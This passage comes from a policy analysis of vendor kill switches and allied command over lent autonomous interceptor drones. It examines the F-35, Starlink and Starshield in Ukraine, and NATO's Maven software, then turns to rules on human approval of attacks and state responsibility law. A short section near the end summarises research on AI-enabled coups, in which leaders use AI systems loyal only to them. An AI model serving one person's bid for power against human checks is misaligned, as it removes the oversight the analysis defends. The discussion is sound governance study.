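The argument resumed in February 2026, when the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, told a radio station that an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be 'Jailbroken'* (2026), The Aviationist's first report on the remark, noted that outsiders could not verify it. A later article in The Aviationist is sceptical. Secure aircraft normally run only software with a valid digital signature, so an owner who changed the code would also need the signing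 keys, the tools to build and test it, and a trusted way to load it.

Tuinman also argued that dependence is mutual, because the Americans need engines that Rolls-Royce makes in Britain (TechSpot). This is partly wrong, since Pratt & Whitney supplies the engines for every version, but the general point has some merit. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer quoted by TWZ, noted that Britain's BAE Systems earned 42 percent of its revenue in the United States in 2023. A cut-off would hurt both sides, though probably the customer first.

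Some customers have negotiated more independence. Israel may operate its jets outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs parts from abroad. Italy asked for less independence. In 2019 one of its wing commanders told The Aviationist that Italy would soon be able to choose which maintenance data left the country. Controlling the data protects secrets but would not keep a jet flying if parts stopped arriving.

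A partner can also lack information about the programme itself. Allison (2026), in *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*, reports that the Pentagon, for the first time in two decades, blocked publication of the annual US report on F-35 production and modernisation. Britain, one of the main partners, had not seen the 2026 edition by September. Without such reports, an owner may not learn about a shortage until its own jets stop flying.

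### Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine

SpaceX can remotely disconnect terminals that use Starlink, its commercial satellite internet service. It did so openly in January 2026, after Russia had mounted terminals on strike drones, by cutting the connection of any terminal moving faster than about 75 to 90 kilometres per hour (DroneXL (2026)). Ukraine thanked the company and then planned a register under which SpaceX would disconnect every terminal that Ukraine had not verified (DroneXL (2026)).

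Ukraine faced the same kind of limit that autumn. Its forces also use Starshield, a military version of the service that SpaceX licenses to the US government. The Pentagon, rather than Ukraine, holds the two contracts that give 3,000 Ukrainian terminals access, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024).

On the night before 14 October 2026, moving Starlink terminals began to drop out at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres per hour. Ukrainian forces had received no warning, according to a post by the communications specialist Serhii Beskrestnov quoted in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Some units cancelled missions. Stanciuc's *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* (2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's statement that interceptor drones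 lost their link above 161 kilometres per hour while chasing Russian jet-powered drones that fly at about 400.

Accounts differed on who had set the limit. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, first said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decided any restrictions (Meduza's *'Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government.'* (2026)). Two US officials told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House. President Donald Trump denied giving it, and so did Musk.

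Full speed returned on 24 October. Musk then wrote that SpaceX had simply enforced its terms and closed a gap that Ukrainian troops had used for drone strikes (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). Beskrestnov, who advises Zelenskyy, objected that long-standing restrictions on the civilian system already made such strikes impossible (PBS News).

Ukraine reported new limits on Starshield in November. One Ukrainian official said every Starshield mission was failing by the third day, while SpaceX insisted that "there has been no change" (Katola (2026), in *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). Senior Ukrainian officials saw the limits as pressure during peace talks. Zelenskyy said they were hindering the interception of Russian drones (PBS News (2026), in *Zelenskyy says Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine's energy defenses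 ahead of winter*). On the seventh day of the limits, Костенко (2026), in *Пентагон заперечує*, reported that the Pentagon had issued a denial.

The dispute was still open on 2 December. Musk maintained that he had restricted only Starlink, Kyiv said that SpaceX had cited a technical issue, and NATO could not tell who was responsible (Vivdych, 2026, in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*).

In October, Ukraine drove vehicles with Starshield terminals into other European countries and tested the terminals at speed. Zelenskyy said they worked normally there. If so, the terminals were not broken, and the limit depended on location. This makes a deliberate setting more likely, though an engineer could have entered the wrong boundary by mistake. Ukraine could not tell from the test whether SpaceX, the Pentagon or the White House had ordered the setting.

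Earlier events show why the contract matters. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request for coverage to attack Russian ships at Sevastopol, fearing a nuclear response. Fortune (2023) pointed out that he was then providing the service free and had no military contract to breach. Reuters later reported that he had also ordered service switched off in parts of Ukraine that year, disrupting a counteroffensive. RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) quotes its analyst Sidharth Kaushal as saying that operators use such a link to guide sea drones and identify targets on video.

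The United States depends on the service too. A global Starlink outage once left the US Navy's uncrewed boats drifting during tests, although nobody had ordered it, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*. The Pentagon has also argued with SpaceX about price. It reportedly pays $25,000 to connect each LUCAS, a one-way attack drone (TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink*). A supplier that can raise the price during a war can ground some drones without cutting off service.

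### Maven Smart System NATO

NATO's communications agency completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir in March 2025. The software combines data from many sources and helps staff at Allied Command Operations follow a battle, plan and select targets. It doesn't fly drones, so if it stopped working, the air commander's staff could still task State A's interceptors, but they would have to assemble a picture of the battle from other systems, which would take longer.

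There is no public evidence that Palantir or Washington can switch off NATO's copy remotely. But NATO depends on updates, valid licences and engineers who know the product, and Palantir is subject to American law. Palantir usually replies to European worries by saying that customers own and control their data. That addresses fears of spying but not of suspension, because a customer can own all its data and still lose the program that reads it.

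NATO and Palantir presented the purchase as a way to speed up decisions, and stressed that it had taken only six months. They did not explain in their announcement who could suspend the software, with how much notice, or what staff would use instead. The contract may cover these points. Until allies can check, planners should keep an older way of passing tasks and practise using it.

| | F-35 | Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine | Maven Smart System NATO |
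|---|---|---|---|
| Remote off switch | No public evidence; the Pentagon denies one | SpaceX has cut off Starlink terminals remotely; who capped Starshield is disputed | No public evidence |
| Main dependence | Parts, support network, mission data | Satellites and account permissions | Updates, licences and engineers |
| Speed of the effect | Gradual | Within seconds | Depends on unpublished terms |
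| What the user can do | Stock parts, negotiate local control | Test at the border, keep a second link | Keep a manual method |

### Terms for the company in State D

State A bought the interceptors, so only State A can enforce the contract with the company. Like Ukraine, the air commander and State B rely on a service that somebody else ordered. State A should therefore require the company to send any notice of suspension to the air commander and State B as well.

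Rights are hard to add later, as the US Air Force learned with the F-35. Its officials regret not obtaining the aircraft's data rights, an omission that has slowed repairs, and have promised to do better with the F-47, the service's next fighter (Losey (2025), in *Allvin*). State A will have the most leverage to obtain rights before it pays for the drones or renews the support contract.

| How the interceptors could stop | Contract term | Technical check |
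|---|---|---|
| The company suspends the licence | Listed grounds, 30 days' notice, and no suspension of a drone in flight | Set a test drone's clock forward 120 days and see whether it starts |
| Updates end | State A may keep using the last version it accepted | Cut every connection to the company for two weeks and fly as usual |
| Only the company can change the code | A third party holds the source code, build tools and a signing key for State A | State A's engineers build, sign and load a harmless change |
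| Recognition data go out of date | State A may write its own data files | Add a new type of hostile drone without the company's help |
| Someone caps speed or area | No new limit without State A's written consent | Fly at full speed inside and outside State B |
| Parts run out | A stock for the whole loan, stored in State B | Compare the stock with measured failure rates |
| State D withdraws its export licence | Notice, and no recall of parts already delivered | None; State A has to rely on the stock |

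The speed cap is worth testing, even though it sounds minor. If State A's interceptors used a satellite link with a limit of 161 kilometres per hour, they would have to slow from 70 metres per second to about 45. The three-kilometre flight in the raid would then take 67 seconds instead of 43, leaving 33 seconds for the decision to fire instead of 57.

State A also needs to calculate how long its stock of parts would last. Suppose each drone flies two hours a day and needs a new motor controller every 50 flight hours. The fleet would use 0.8 controllers a day, or 72 during the 90-day loan. If State A keeps only 24 and State D's government withdraws the export licence, the first drones would stop for lack of a controller about a month later.

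These checks are better at finding dependence than at finding a hidden switch. A drone that flies for two weeks without contacting the company doesn't need a daily permission signal, but it might still respond to a shutdown command that nobody has sent yet. To reduce that risk, State A's engineers would have to read the source code, build the program themselves and load their own copy. Even then, a component with its own software could contain a hidden switch. A switch also needs a way to receive its signal, so the engineers should list every receiver on the drone and disconnect those it doesn't need.

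The company may reasonably want to keep a way to disable its product. An enemy could capture a drone, or an update could make the whole fleet dangerous. A company's intervention can also be useful, as when SpaceX's action against Russian drones helped Ukraine. State A can meet this concern by holding the power itself. The company would report the danger and recommend a shutdown, and State A's duty officer would decide. The signing key should stay in a safe that two people must open together, because a thief with the key could load false software onto all 20 drones.

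State D's government is harder to bind. It can promise not to withdraw the export licence during the loan, but a later government or parliament could break the promise, and no clause would ensure that parts are available. State A should still ask for the promise, because it would at least make a sudden refusal embarrassing, but should plan its stocks as if the promise did not exist.

### Terms for State B

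State B needs its own agreement with State A and NATO. It would keep the right to refuse any take-off immediately and without giving a reason. In return, it would accept landings and leave the control frequency in place until every interceptor was on the ground. If its regulator suspended the drones' permission to fly, the suspension would apply from the next take-off, unless the fault that prompted it made staying in the air more dangerous than landing.

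State B should also ask to see the suspension terms in State A's contract with the company. The interceptors protect State B's power station, and it may be counting on 20 drones that a company in another country can ground. If State A refuses because the terms are commercially secret, State B could ask for a short written statement of who can suspend the drones, on what grounds and with how much notice.

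The parties can test the agreement with two drills. In the first, with four drones in the air, State B would announce that the airfield was closing, and the testers would check whether the tower, the frequency office and the console operator all understood that landings could continue. A week later, the company would send a mock notice of suspension at two in the morning. The testers would time how long the notice took to reach the air commander's duty officer and the people in State B who would have to find another way to defend the power station.

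## Deciding whose rule prevails when allies disagree

State A, State B and the company in State D can each keep the interceptors on the ground. Once the interceptors are flying, the allies may still disagree about whether an interceptor may attack without a person's approval. A raid will be over before their governments can discuss it, so they have to decide beforehand whose rule prevails.

### One attack under three national rules

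In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (2026), independent researcher Burak Oktenli describes three allies that share a network connecting sensors to weapons. The first ally requires a person to authorise each attack. The second lets a weapon attack by itself inside an area commanders have approved in advance. The third treats the same attack as routine self-defence that needs no specific permission. Their equipment is fully compatible, but nothing in it determines which rule applies.

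The cautious ally may therefore learn afterwards that it took part in an attack its own rules would have forbidden. Oktenli distinguishes this from the more familiar danger that two enemies misread each other's automated responses. Here the most permissive member's rule has consequences for the whole coalition. Command responsibility could lie with the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors found the target or the commander who configured the network, and nobody has decided in advance which it is. Oktenli presents this as a foreseeable problem rather than a current crisis.

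The interceptors fit his description well. State C's radar finds a target, the air commander's network assigns one of State A's drones to it, and the drone attacks the target over State B. State A's transfer letter requires a person to approve each attack over land. Suppose State B would allow automatic attacks inside a marked area around the power station during an air raid alarm, and State C considers any attack on a drone approaching its radar crew to be self-defence.

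### How far Germany and the United States differ

Oktenli's main evidence that allies diverge is a contrast between Germany and the United States. He cites Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, whose signatories rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which permits such weapons if people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

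The German half of this contrast is out of date. The coalition that signed the agreement left office in 2025, and the defence ministry has since adopted a new AI concept, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (BMVg, 2026), which took effect on 9 April 2026. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one designed primarily to use lethal force against people alone. The weapon must also perceive, assess, decide, act and learn without any human influence or control. Hardly any weapon would meet all these conditions. A drone that hunts other drones, for example, doesn't meet the first because its targets aren't people.

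The ministry also distinguishes human control from human interaction. Eckert (2026) reports in *Autonome Waffen* that the ministry thinks a weapon could act without further human involvement in two cases. A ship's defences could fight off missiles, drones and attack boats by themselves once a person has released them. More controversially, a weapon could lay down suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers. In 2020 the German government wrote that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon. The ministry still maintains that the decision to use force stays with people, but it would not tell Eckert which steps of an attack a person has to decide.

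The law of armed conflict doesn't fill the gap. The German parliament's research service studied what that law requires in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), completed on 6 November. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, quotes the study's conclusion that the law does not prescribe which decisions need a human or how much involvement is enough. According to Wiegold, a person still monitors target selection for Germany's new loitering munitions, drones that circle before diving at a target, but the software does much of the work and the operator only confirms its steps. Christian Marxsen, a legal scholar, argues in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (2026) that human control still needs a more precise definition.

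The American definitions have lasted better. The Pentagon reissued its directive on 25 January 2023, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, and its definitions were still in force, though disputed, when Tan (2026) wrote *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* in July. Sari (2026) quotes the central definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further help from its operator. The weapon doesn't have to target people or be able to learn. An American lawyer would therefore classify State A's interceptor in automatic mode as an autonomous weapon, while the German ministry would not classify it as a lethal autonomous weapon, and both countries might let it attack.

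The United States and Germany now hardly differ on ship defence. Sari notes that the American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, searches for, tracks and fires at incoming targets without operator input during the engagement. The German ministry's first example describes much the same thing.

They differ more over international rules. Germany takes part in efforts to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons. According to Fersen's *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (2026), the United States pressed for looser wording, above all on human judgement, at talks in Geneva in September 2026. GovConExec reported that NATO's science organisation published a report on "meaningful human control" in January 2026, but Oktenli says the United States rejects that phrase. In a survey cited in Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), 72 percent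 of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans.

A treaty is unlikely to settle the matter soon. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 produced no binding rules, which Wiegold considers a failure. But The Science Diplomat reported that month that experts have two years to draft a text.

Allies do diverge, but less than Oktenli suggests, and their differences have shifted within a few years. A drafter who asks a government for its policy on "autonomous weapons" may get an answer about a category that excludes the weapon in question. It would be better to ask what the government permits this particular drone to do, when it decided that, and who can change the decision.

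### A raid to test the rules

Four parties could plausibly have the final word: whichever state has the strictest rule, the owner of the weapon, the state under attack or the allied commander. A large raid shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 20 hostile drones come within range of the power station over 60 seconds. Better consoles have cut the time for each approval from 15 seconds to 10. One operator who approves each attack separately can clear

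60 ÷ 10 = 6

targets, which leaves 14. If each of those 14 has a 10 percent chance of disabling the power station, and the chances are independent, the station goes dark with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.77.

The raid and the 10 percent figure are invented. On a night with a single stray drone, requiring approval would do almost no harm and could save a light aircraft that the radar has mislabelled. The best rule for the raid may therefore be wrong for the rest of the year.

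### The strictest rule governs

Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in a form that software can read before the allies field a shared system. The system would then apply the most restrictive declared threshold by default and record which one it applied at the moment of action. Allies would also rehearse their disagreements in coalition exercises. The declarations for the interceptors might look like this.

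| Item | State A | State B | State C | What the network applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval over land | A person approves each attack | None needed in the marked area during an alarm | None needed in self-defence | A person approves each attack |
| Area | Not within 5 km of the eastern border | Not over the no-fire areas on its map | No limit | Outside the border strip and the no-fire areas |
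| Link lost after approval | Break off | Continue | Continue for 10 seconds | Break off |

A government can accept this rule without trusting any other government's law. State C's radar, for example, will never help with an attack that State C's parliament has forbidden. The rule also errs towards sparing targets, which is usually the easier mistake to correct, because a commander can send another weapon after a spared target but cannot undo a collision. Software can apply the rule in milliseconds, because it only has to check whether every declaration permits the attack.

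In the raid, however, the rule blocks 14 of the 20 attacks. State B's people live beside the power station and would have accepted automatic fire, but the network applies State A's rule. No other weapon can make up for the lost attacks, because the 60 seconds are over.

The strictest rule is also not always clear. Applying it works for permission to attack, where the network can require every state's consent, but fails when states give conflicting instructions about what a drone must do. For example, State A might require a drone that breaks off to fly straight back to the airfield, while State B forbids it to cross the town in between. Neither instruction is stricter, and the drone cannot obey both. The parties have to find such conflicts in advance by comparing their declarations line by line, which is one good reason to put the declarations in writing.

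The rule also gives great power to a state that contributes little. State C supplies only radar data, but if its parliament required a minister's approval for each attack, all 20 drones would stop attacking. A state that isn't under attack also has little reason to loosen its rule. Its allies may resent this. Stanley-Lockman warned that allies might see a country with stricter standards for military AI as not sharing the risk to life equally. One remedy is to count only the states whose equipment takes part in a given attack. If State C objected, the network could then drop its data and use another radar.

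An enemy could exploit the rule in two ways. If it knew that a person approves every attack and that one operator is on duty, it would know to send more than six drones. It could also tailor provocations to the gaps between national rules, as Oktenli argued in Global Security Review. Publishing those rules, which he also proposed there, would make this easier. The general principles could be public, but the number of operators and the exact thresholds should stay secret.

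The second is forgery. Lin-Greenberg points out that enemies can tamper with the data allies share, and will look for the ally with the weakest safeguards. Under the strictest-rule system, an enemy could stop the whole network from attacking by forging a single declaration that forbids all attacks. Each declaration therefore needs a digital signature, and the consoles should sound an alarm whenever a declaration becomes stricter during a raid.

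The logging and rehearsal parts of the proposal are easier to accept because they would help under any of the four rules. A simulated raid would show State A's ministers, before a real attack, that 14 drones would get through under their approval rule. They might then pay for more operators or change the rule.

### The owner decides

An owner's rule would apply State A's threshold to its drones wherever they fly and whoever directs them. Every weapon has one owner, so allies would not have to rank their national laws. State A has tested the software and knows where it fails. National caveats already work in much the same way. State A could also lend its drones without asking its parliament to approve another country's rules.

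The owner's rule also works better for a mixed force than the strictest rule does. If State B had 14 automatic interceptors of its own, the network could assign six targets to State A's drones and the rest to State B's interceptors. Under the strictest rule, State B's interceptors would have to wait for approval too.

If only State A's drones are available, six targets are again cleared and 14 are left. If State A were the permissive ally, its drones could attack automatically over a city whose government had never agreed to that. Applying the owner's rule lets the lending state keep to its own principles, but the debris falls on people in another country.

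One ally's rule can also commit the others to a fight. In Global Security Review, Oktenli describes how one ally's autonomous system could engage an enemy too quickly for consultation and leave the United States with an escalation it never chose. Suppose one of State A's drones automatically attacked a crewed Russian aircraft at the border. Every ally, including State B, would have to deal with Russia's response, although State A alone had written the rule.

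### The defended state decides

State B has the most at stake. If the defence fails, its power station stops working, and if a drone attacks the wrong aircraft, the wreckage falls on its streets. Its officials know where the rescue helicopters fly. The people living under the flight path can vote out State B's government for accepting the risk, but they have no vote in State A. These are strong reasons to let State B choose between the two dangers.

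In the raid, State B would choose automatic fire inside the marked area, and the network could send a drone after all 20 targets. But State A may have locked the automatic mode over land or left it out of the software, in which case State B couldn't order State A's drones to use it. State A could also object that its drones would be killing under a rule its parliament had rejected, and it might stop lending them.

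A defended state may want stricter rules than its allies do. Lin-Greenberg suggests that public opposition might lead the German or South Korean government to oppose an ally's use of AI-enabled lethal weapons on its territory, even during a war. American commanders in Germany would then have to follow a stricter rule than their own.

The rule is also hard to apply in some cases. Over the open sea, there may be no defended state. A hostile drone may also cross State B on its way to a neighbour, and State B might prefer to let it fly on rather than bring it down over one of its own towns. The neighbour is under threat, but State B would suffer the damage from shooting the drone down. A treaty between the two could settle whose rule applies, but the drone's position doesn't give the network enough information to decide.

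### The allied commander decides

Unlike any of the governments, a commander can see the whole raid, knows how many operators are on duty and can adapt as the numbers change. The allies have already moved some way toward delegating such decisions to commanders by giving SACEUR authority over drone shootdowns in the Baltic states. In *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (2025), Mike Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal who now works for the software company Oracle, argues that NATO should give the people closest to the fighting authority to decide in advance, because a war with an equally powerful enemy could require hundreds of strikes a day. Oracle sells the kind of cloud computing he recommends, but his argument about the number of strikes holds regardless.

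Oktenli argues that the chain of command does not resolve the disagreement. NATO's targeting process is deliberate, and a commander makes decisions at several points in it. Autonomous weapons are meant to operate faster than that, so in his view anyone who appeals to the commander's authority is describing the slow process that autonomy replaces.

Oktenli is right about decisions during the attack, because nobody will call the air commander 20 times in 60 seconds. But the commander can make the important choice earlier, as the captain does in the German ministry's ship example by releasing the defences before the missiles arrive. An air commander who hears that 20 drones are ten minutes away has time to choose a mode, move a patrol and bring in more operators. Oktenli's objection therefore applies much less to a commander who sets the conditions for firing than to one who wants to approve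 each shot.

The commander's authority comes from the states and is limited to what they transfer. State A's letter allows attacks without individual approval only over the sea, so the air commander can't choose automatic fire over the power station. If NATO claimed a right to override such limits, cautious allies would probably keep their drones at home.

But the air commander can put four operators on duty, who together could approve 24 attacks in 60 seconds. That is more than enough for the raid, and no one would have to change a law. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, so four posts would take about 20. In this case, much of the argument over whose rule prevails depends on whether someone will pay for 15 more operators.

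### A combined rule for the interceptors

None of the four rules works well alone, but the parties can combine them by separating the power to forbid an attack from the power to choose among the attacks that nobody has forbidden. State A and State B both have good claims to the first power, and the air commander is best placed to use the second.

| Party | What it decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| State A | Which modes its drones may use, and where | In the transfer letter |
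| State B | Where nobody may attack, and whether to allow automatic modes over its land | Before the drones arrive, with changes between raids |
| State C | Whether the network may use its data for attacks that no person has approved | Before it connects the radar |
| Air commander | The mode, the number of operators and the assignment of targets, within those limits | Before and during a raid |
| Network | The strictest declared rule, if limits conflict or a declaration is missing | During an attack |

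State C can withdraw its data but can't stop State A's drones. Its crew keep the right to defend themselves with their own weapons, since few governments would send people abroad without that right. The parties should define self-defence narrowly, for example as firing at a drone that is within two kilometres of the radar and heading towards it. Otherwise State C could describe the defence of the whole city as self-defence and avoid every other limit.

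The raid still needs an exception for nights when fewer than four operators are available. The letter could add:

> If more hostile drones approach the power station than the operators on duty can approve as targets one at a time, an operator may approve up to four together. All four must be inside the marked area, on similar courses and identified as hostile. The air commander's duty officer must announce to State A and State B when group approval starts and ends.

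One operator could then clear 20 targets with five approvals in 50 seconds, but would have two and a half seconds for each target instead of ten. The operator would be more likely to miss a light aircraft among the 20 tracks. Because the clause loosens State A's own rule, State A has to decide whether to accept this greater risk, and it should do so after watching a simulation with a light aircraft hidden among the drones.

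The clause would also matter when an interceptor loses its link. The German parliamentary study that Wiegold quotes collects conditions under which a weapon might continue without contact. The weapon should be limited to a specific target identified beforehand, within a tightly drawn area and period, and should deactivate itself or return safely if it reaches the edge of the area or the period ends. An individually approved target could meet the first condition, but an operator who has glanced at a group for ten seconds has hardly identified each target in it. The interceptors should therefore break off from group-approved targets if they lose the link, even if State A later allows them to continue against others.

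### What shared authority prevents

Under any of these arrangements, several governments have to cooperate before NATO can use the interceptors. That slows the response, but it may also help prevent a single government from misusing them.

A leader who wants to misuse an army normally needs soldiers who will obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders could remove this check by replacing people with AI systems loyal only to them. The paper is about seizing power within one country, so only part of its argument applies to an alliance. Sharing control of a system among allies can restore some of this check. If a Dutch officer must approve attacks by another country's drone, that country's leader can't rely on the drone's obedience alone, because the officer may refuse, as General Jackson did at Pristina.

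NATO's consensus rule is a further barrier, because an operation needs the agreement of all 32 allies to start. If each ally had a 97 percent chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance that all of them agreed would be

0.97³² ≈ 0.38.

This isn't a forecast, because governments bargain with each other rather than deciding independently. It does show that one government would find it hard to start an abusive operation in NATO's name, and that a justified operation could easily fail to start.

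Consensus protects a dissenting ally much less once an operation is under way, because an ally that changes its mind can withdraw its own forces but cannot end the operation for everyone. Germany withdrew its AWACS crews in 2011, and NATO kept flying without them. The effect of a withdrawal also depends on what the ally owns. Lin-Greenberg recounts that in the Kosovo war of 1999, many allies had few precision weapons and little training in using them, so a small number of countries carried out most of the air campaign. Most of the others could have left without changing much, whereas an American withdrawal would probably have ended the campaign. Autonomous weapons could make this inequality worse if only a few allies can afford to build them.

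### The danger of paralysis

Lin-Greenberg sees slow shared decisions mainly as a weakness. Allies have different interests and must negotiate compromises, which can leave them unable to respond decisively in a crisis, and AI shortens the time they have to decide. He describes an American exercise in which a sensor in space spotted a simulated ship it couldn't identify. The network automatically sent another platform for a closer look, and the software then chose a destroyer to attack the ship. An alliance could receive such a recommendation before its members had agreed whether to attack ships at all. He expects loose coalitions to have more trouble than NATO because they lack its institutions.

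Suspicion between allies adds to the delay. In 2018 surveys, 43 percent of people in Turkey trusted AI, compared with 21 percent in Canada. If officials differ in the same way, one government might act on a computer's warning while another asked for a human analyst to check it. An enemy could also circulate a fake video of an allied leader threatening to abandon the others, and governments would lose hours confirming it was fake.

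These are good reasons to decide early, but not to give up shared authority. Allies can spend months negotiating the rules for a drone raid and then apply them in a second, as they have long done for ballistic missiles. The objection is stronger for situations nobody has foreseen. For example, a raid by drones carrying prisoners' photographs and a surrender message would fit none of the categories in the declarations. The system would default to the strictest rule, and the defenders might lose the power station while officials argued about what the drones were.

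### Acting outside the alliance

The more serious doubt about shared authority is that a government can bypass it. NATO's consensus rule applies only to NATO operations, so a state needs no ally's permission to use forces it has kept under national command. Allies disagreed bitterly about the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but the United States went ahead with a coalition of more than three dozen countries.

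The forces that states keep for themselves will soon include many more autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon is building a national Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on the guidance for setting it up, which the command's planners issued two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it. Any drones the command receives will always stay under American full command, and only American commanders will direct them unless the President places some under the operational control of an ally or NATO. No declared threshold or allied operator would limit the drones that remain under American control.

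Lin-Greenberg notes that support from allies helps persuade people at home and abroad that a military action is legitimate. A government that bypasses the alliance and acts alone gives up this support, and it may also lose access to its allies' airfields, radar and airspace. A large power can often act despite these losses, but a small one that depends on its neighbours' radar may not be able to, so shared authority restrains the weaker members of an alliance more than the strongest.

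Allied control prevents State A from misusing its interceptors only while they are on loan. Suppose State A's government wants to use them to bring down journalists' drones filming protests in its capital. It can't during the loan, because the interceptors are in State B and an allied operator approves their attacks. But it can give 48 hours' notice, take them home and have its own crews operate them, and its allies would have no right to stop it.

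They might not even get the two days, because the transfer letter lets State A take the drones back at once for a safety fault. State B and the air commander should ask for a clause that requires State A to name the fault when it does so and to share the test data within a week. The clause wouldn't keep the drones at State B's airfield, but State A would have to fabricate test data if it had made up the fault.

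## Assigning responsibility after an incident

If one of State A's interceptors destroyed a light aircraft over State B, the victims' families would want to know which government answers for the deaths, so State A would also need honestly reported test data. The transfer letter names the officers who could have stopped the drone, and NATO's accountability principle calls for clear human responsibility, but a court could not tell from either who owes compensation. It would have to decide which state the attack is attributable to and whether the attack broke a legal obligation. A state may owe nothing even for an attack attributed to it, because a mistake made despite reasonable precautions may be lawful.

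### The rules on lent forces

Lawyers usually start from two sets of articles by the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. The *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) cover states. The *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) cover bodies such as the UN and NATO. Neither set is a treaty, but courts often rely on both.

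| Article | Rule in plain words | Example with the interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| States, 6 | If one state puts its officials or troops at another's disposal, their acts count as the borrower's when they exercise the borrower's governmental authority | State A lends its drone crews to State B, whose officers alone direct them |
| States, 8 | A private party's act counts as a state's if the state instructed, directed or controlled it | The company installs an update on State D's orders |
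| States, 16 | A state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act answers for its help | State C sends radar data although it knows State A is using them to attack civilians |
| States, 47 | Several states can be responsible for one act, and a claimant may pursue each, but not for more than the total loss | States A and B jointly order an unlawful attack |
| Organisations, 7 | Lent troops' acts count as the organisation's if it has effective control over that conduct | The air commander's staff choose the target and approve the attack |
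| Organisations, 48 | An organisation and a state can be responsible for the same act | NATO approves an attack that State A could and should have stopped |

Article 6 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which attributes the conduct of a borrowed state organ to the borrowing state, rarely applies to allied operations. Under the Commission's commentary, the borrowing state must have exclusive direction and control. A state that lends forces but keeps full command, national caveats and a red card (the power to veto a mission) has not given up that control. In *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014), which concerned a shooting at a checkpoint in Iraq, the European Court of Human Rights found that the Netherlands had not placed its troops at Britain's disposal, even though they served under a British officer's operational control.

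Under Article 7 of the Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations, responsibility depends on who controlled the particular act, so it can shift during one flight. For example, the air commander may control the choice of target while one state controls the software that recognises it. A drone is not an official or a unit, so lawyers look at the people who directed it, prepared it or failed to stop it.

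Article 16 requires the helping state to know the circumstances of the wrongful act, and the commentary adds that the state must also intend to facilitate that act. Lawyers disagree about how much weight to give the commentary, but under either reading State C would not be liable under Article 16 for an honest radar error.

### A commander's guilt is a separate matter

Unlike these articles, Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, can make an officer criminally liable. A military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his or her effective command and control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

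To convict a commander for a subordinate's actions, a prosecutor must show that the subordinate committed a crime, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. A drone has neither, and an honest misidentification like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 would not normally qualify. A state could still owe compensation for an attack for which nobody goes to prison, and convicting an officer would not release the state from its own responsibility.

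### Three rulings on who had control

In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights joined two cases from Kosovo. In the first, boys had found unexploded cluster bombs from NATO's 1999 air campaign, and one boy died when a bomb went off. His father blamed French troops for failing to mark or clear the site. In the second, Ruzhdi Saramati complained that the NATO-led force had detained him unlawfully.

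The judges attributed both the failure to clear the bombs and the detention to the UN. Clearing the bombs was part of the UN mission's mandate. The Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the force that carried out the detention and delegated only operational command. The UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the court could not hear either case.

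In *Al-Jedda* (2011), the same court reached a different result about Iraq. British forces had held a man in Basra for more than three years without charge, and Britain relied on *Behrami* to argue that the detention was the UN's act. The court held that the detention was Britain's act because the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over those troops, and it found the detention unlawful.

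The court distinguished the two situations instead of overruling *Behrami*. In Kosovo, the Security Council had created the mission and defined its powers before the troops arrived, whereas the coalition was occupying Iraq before the UN authorised it. Still, the ultimate-control test fits badly with Article 7. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) gives operational control more weight, since ultimate control hardly implies a part in the act. That reading would bring responsibility much closer to an air commander who assigns targets.

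Attributing an act to an organisation can leave victims without a court that can hear their claims. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands held in 2012 that the UN was immune from a suit over the Srebrenica massacre, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted this. Families in State B would therefore have good reason to sue State A instead of NATO.

### The Dutch reasoning on the power to prevent

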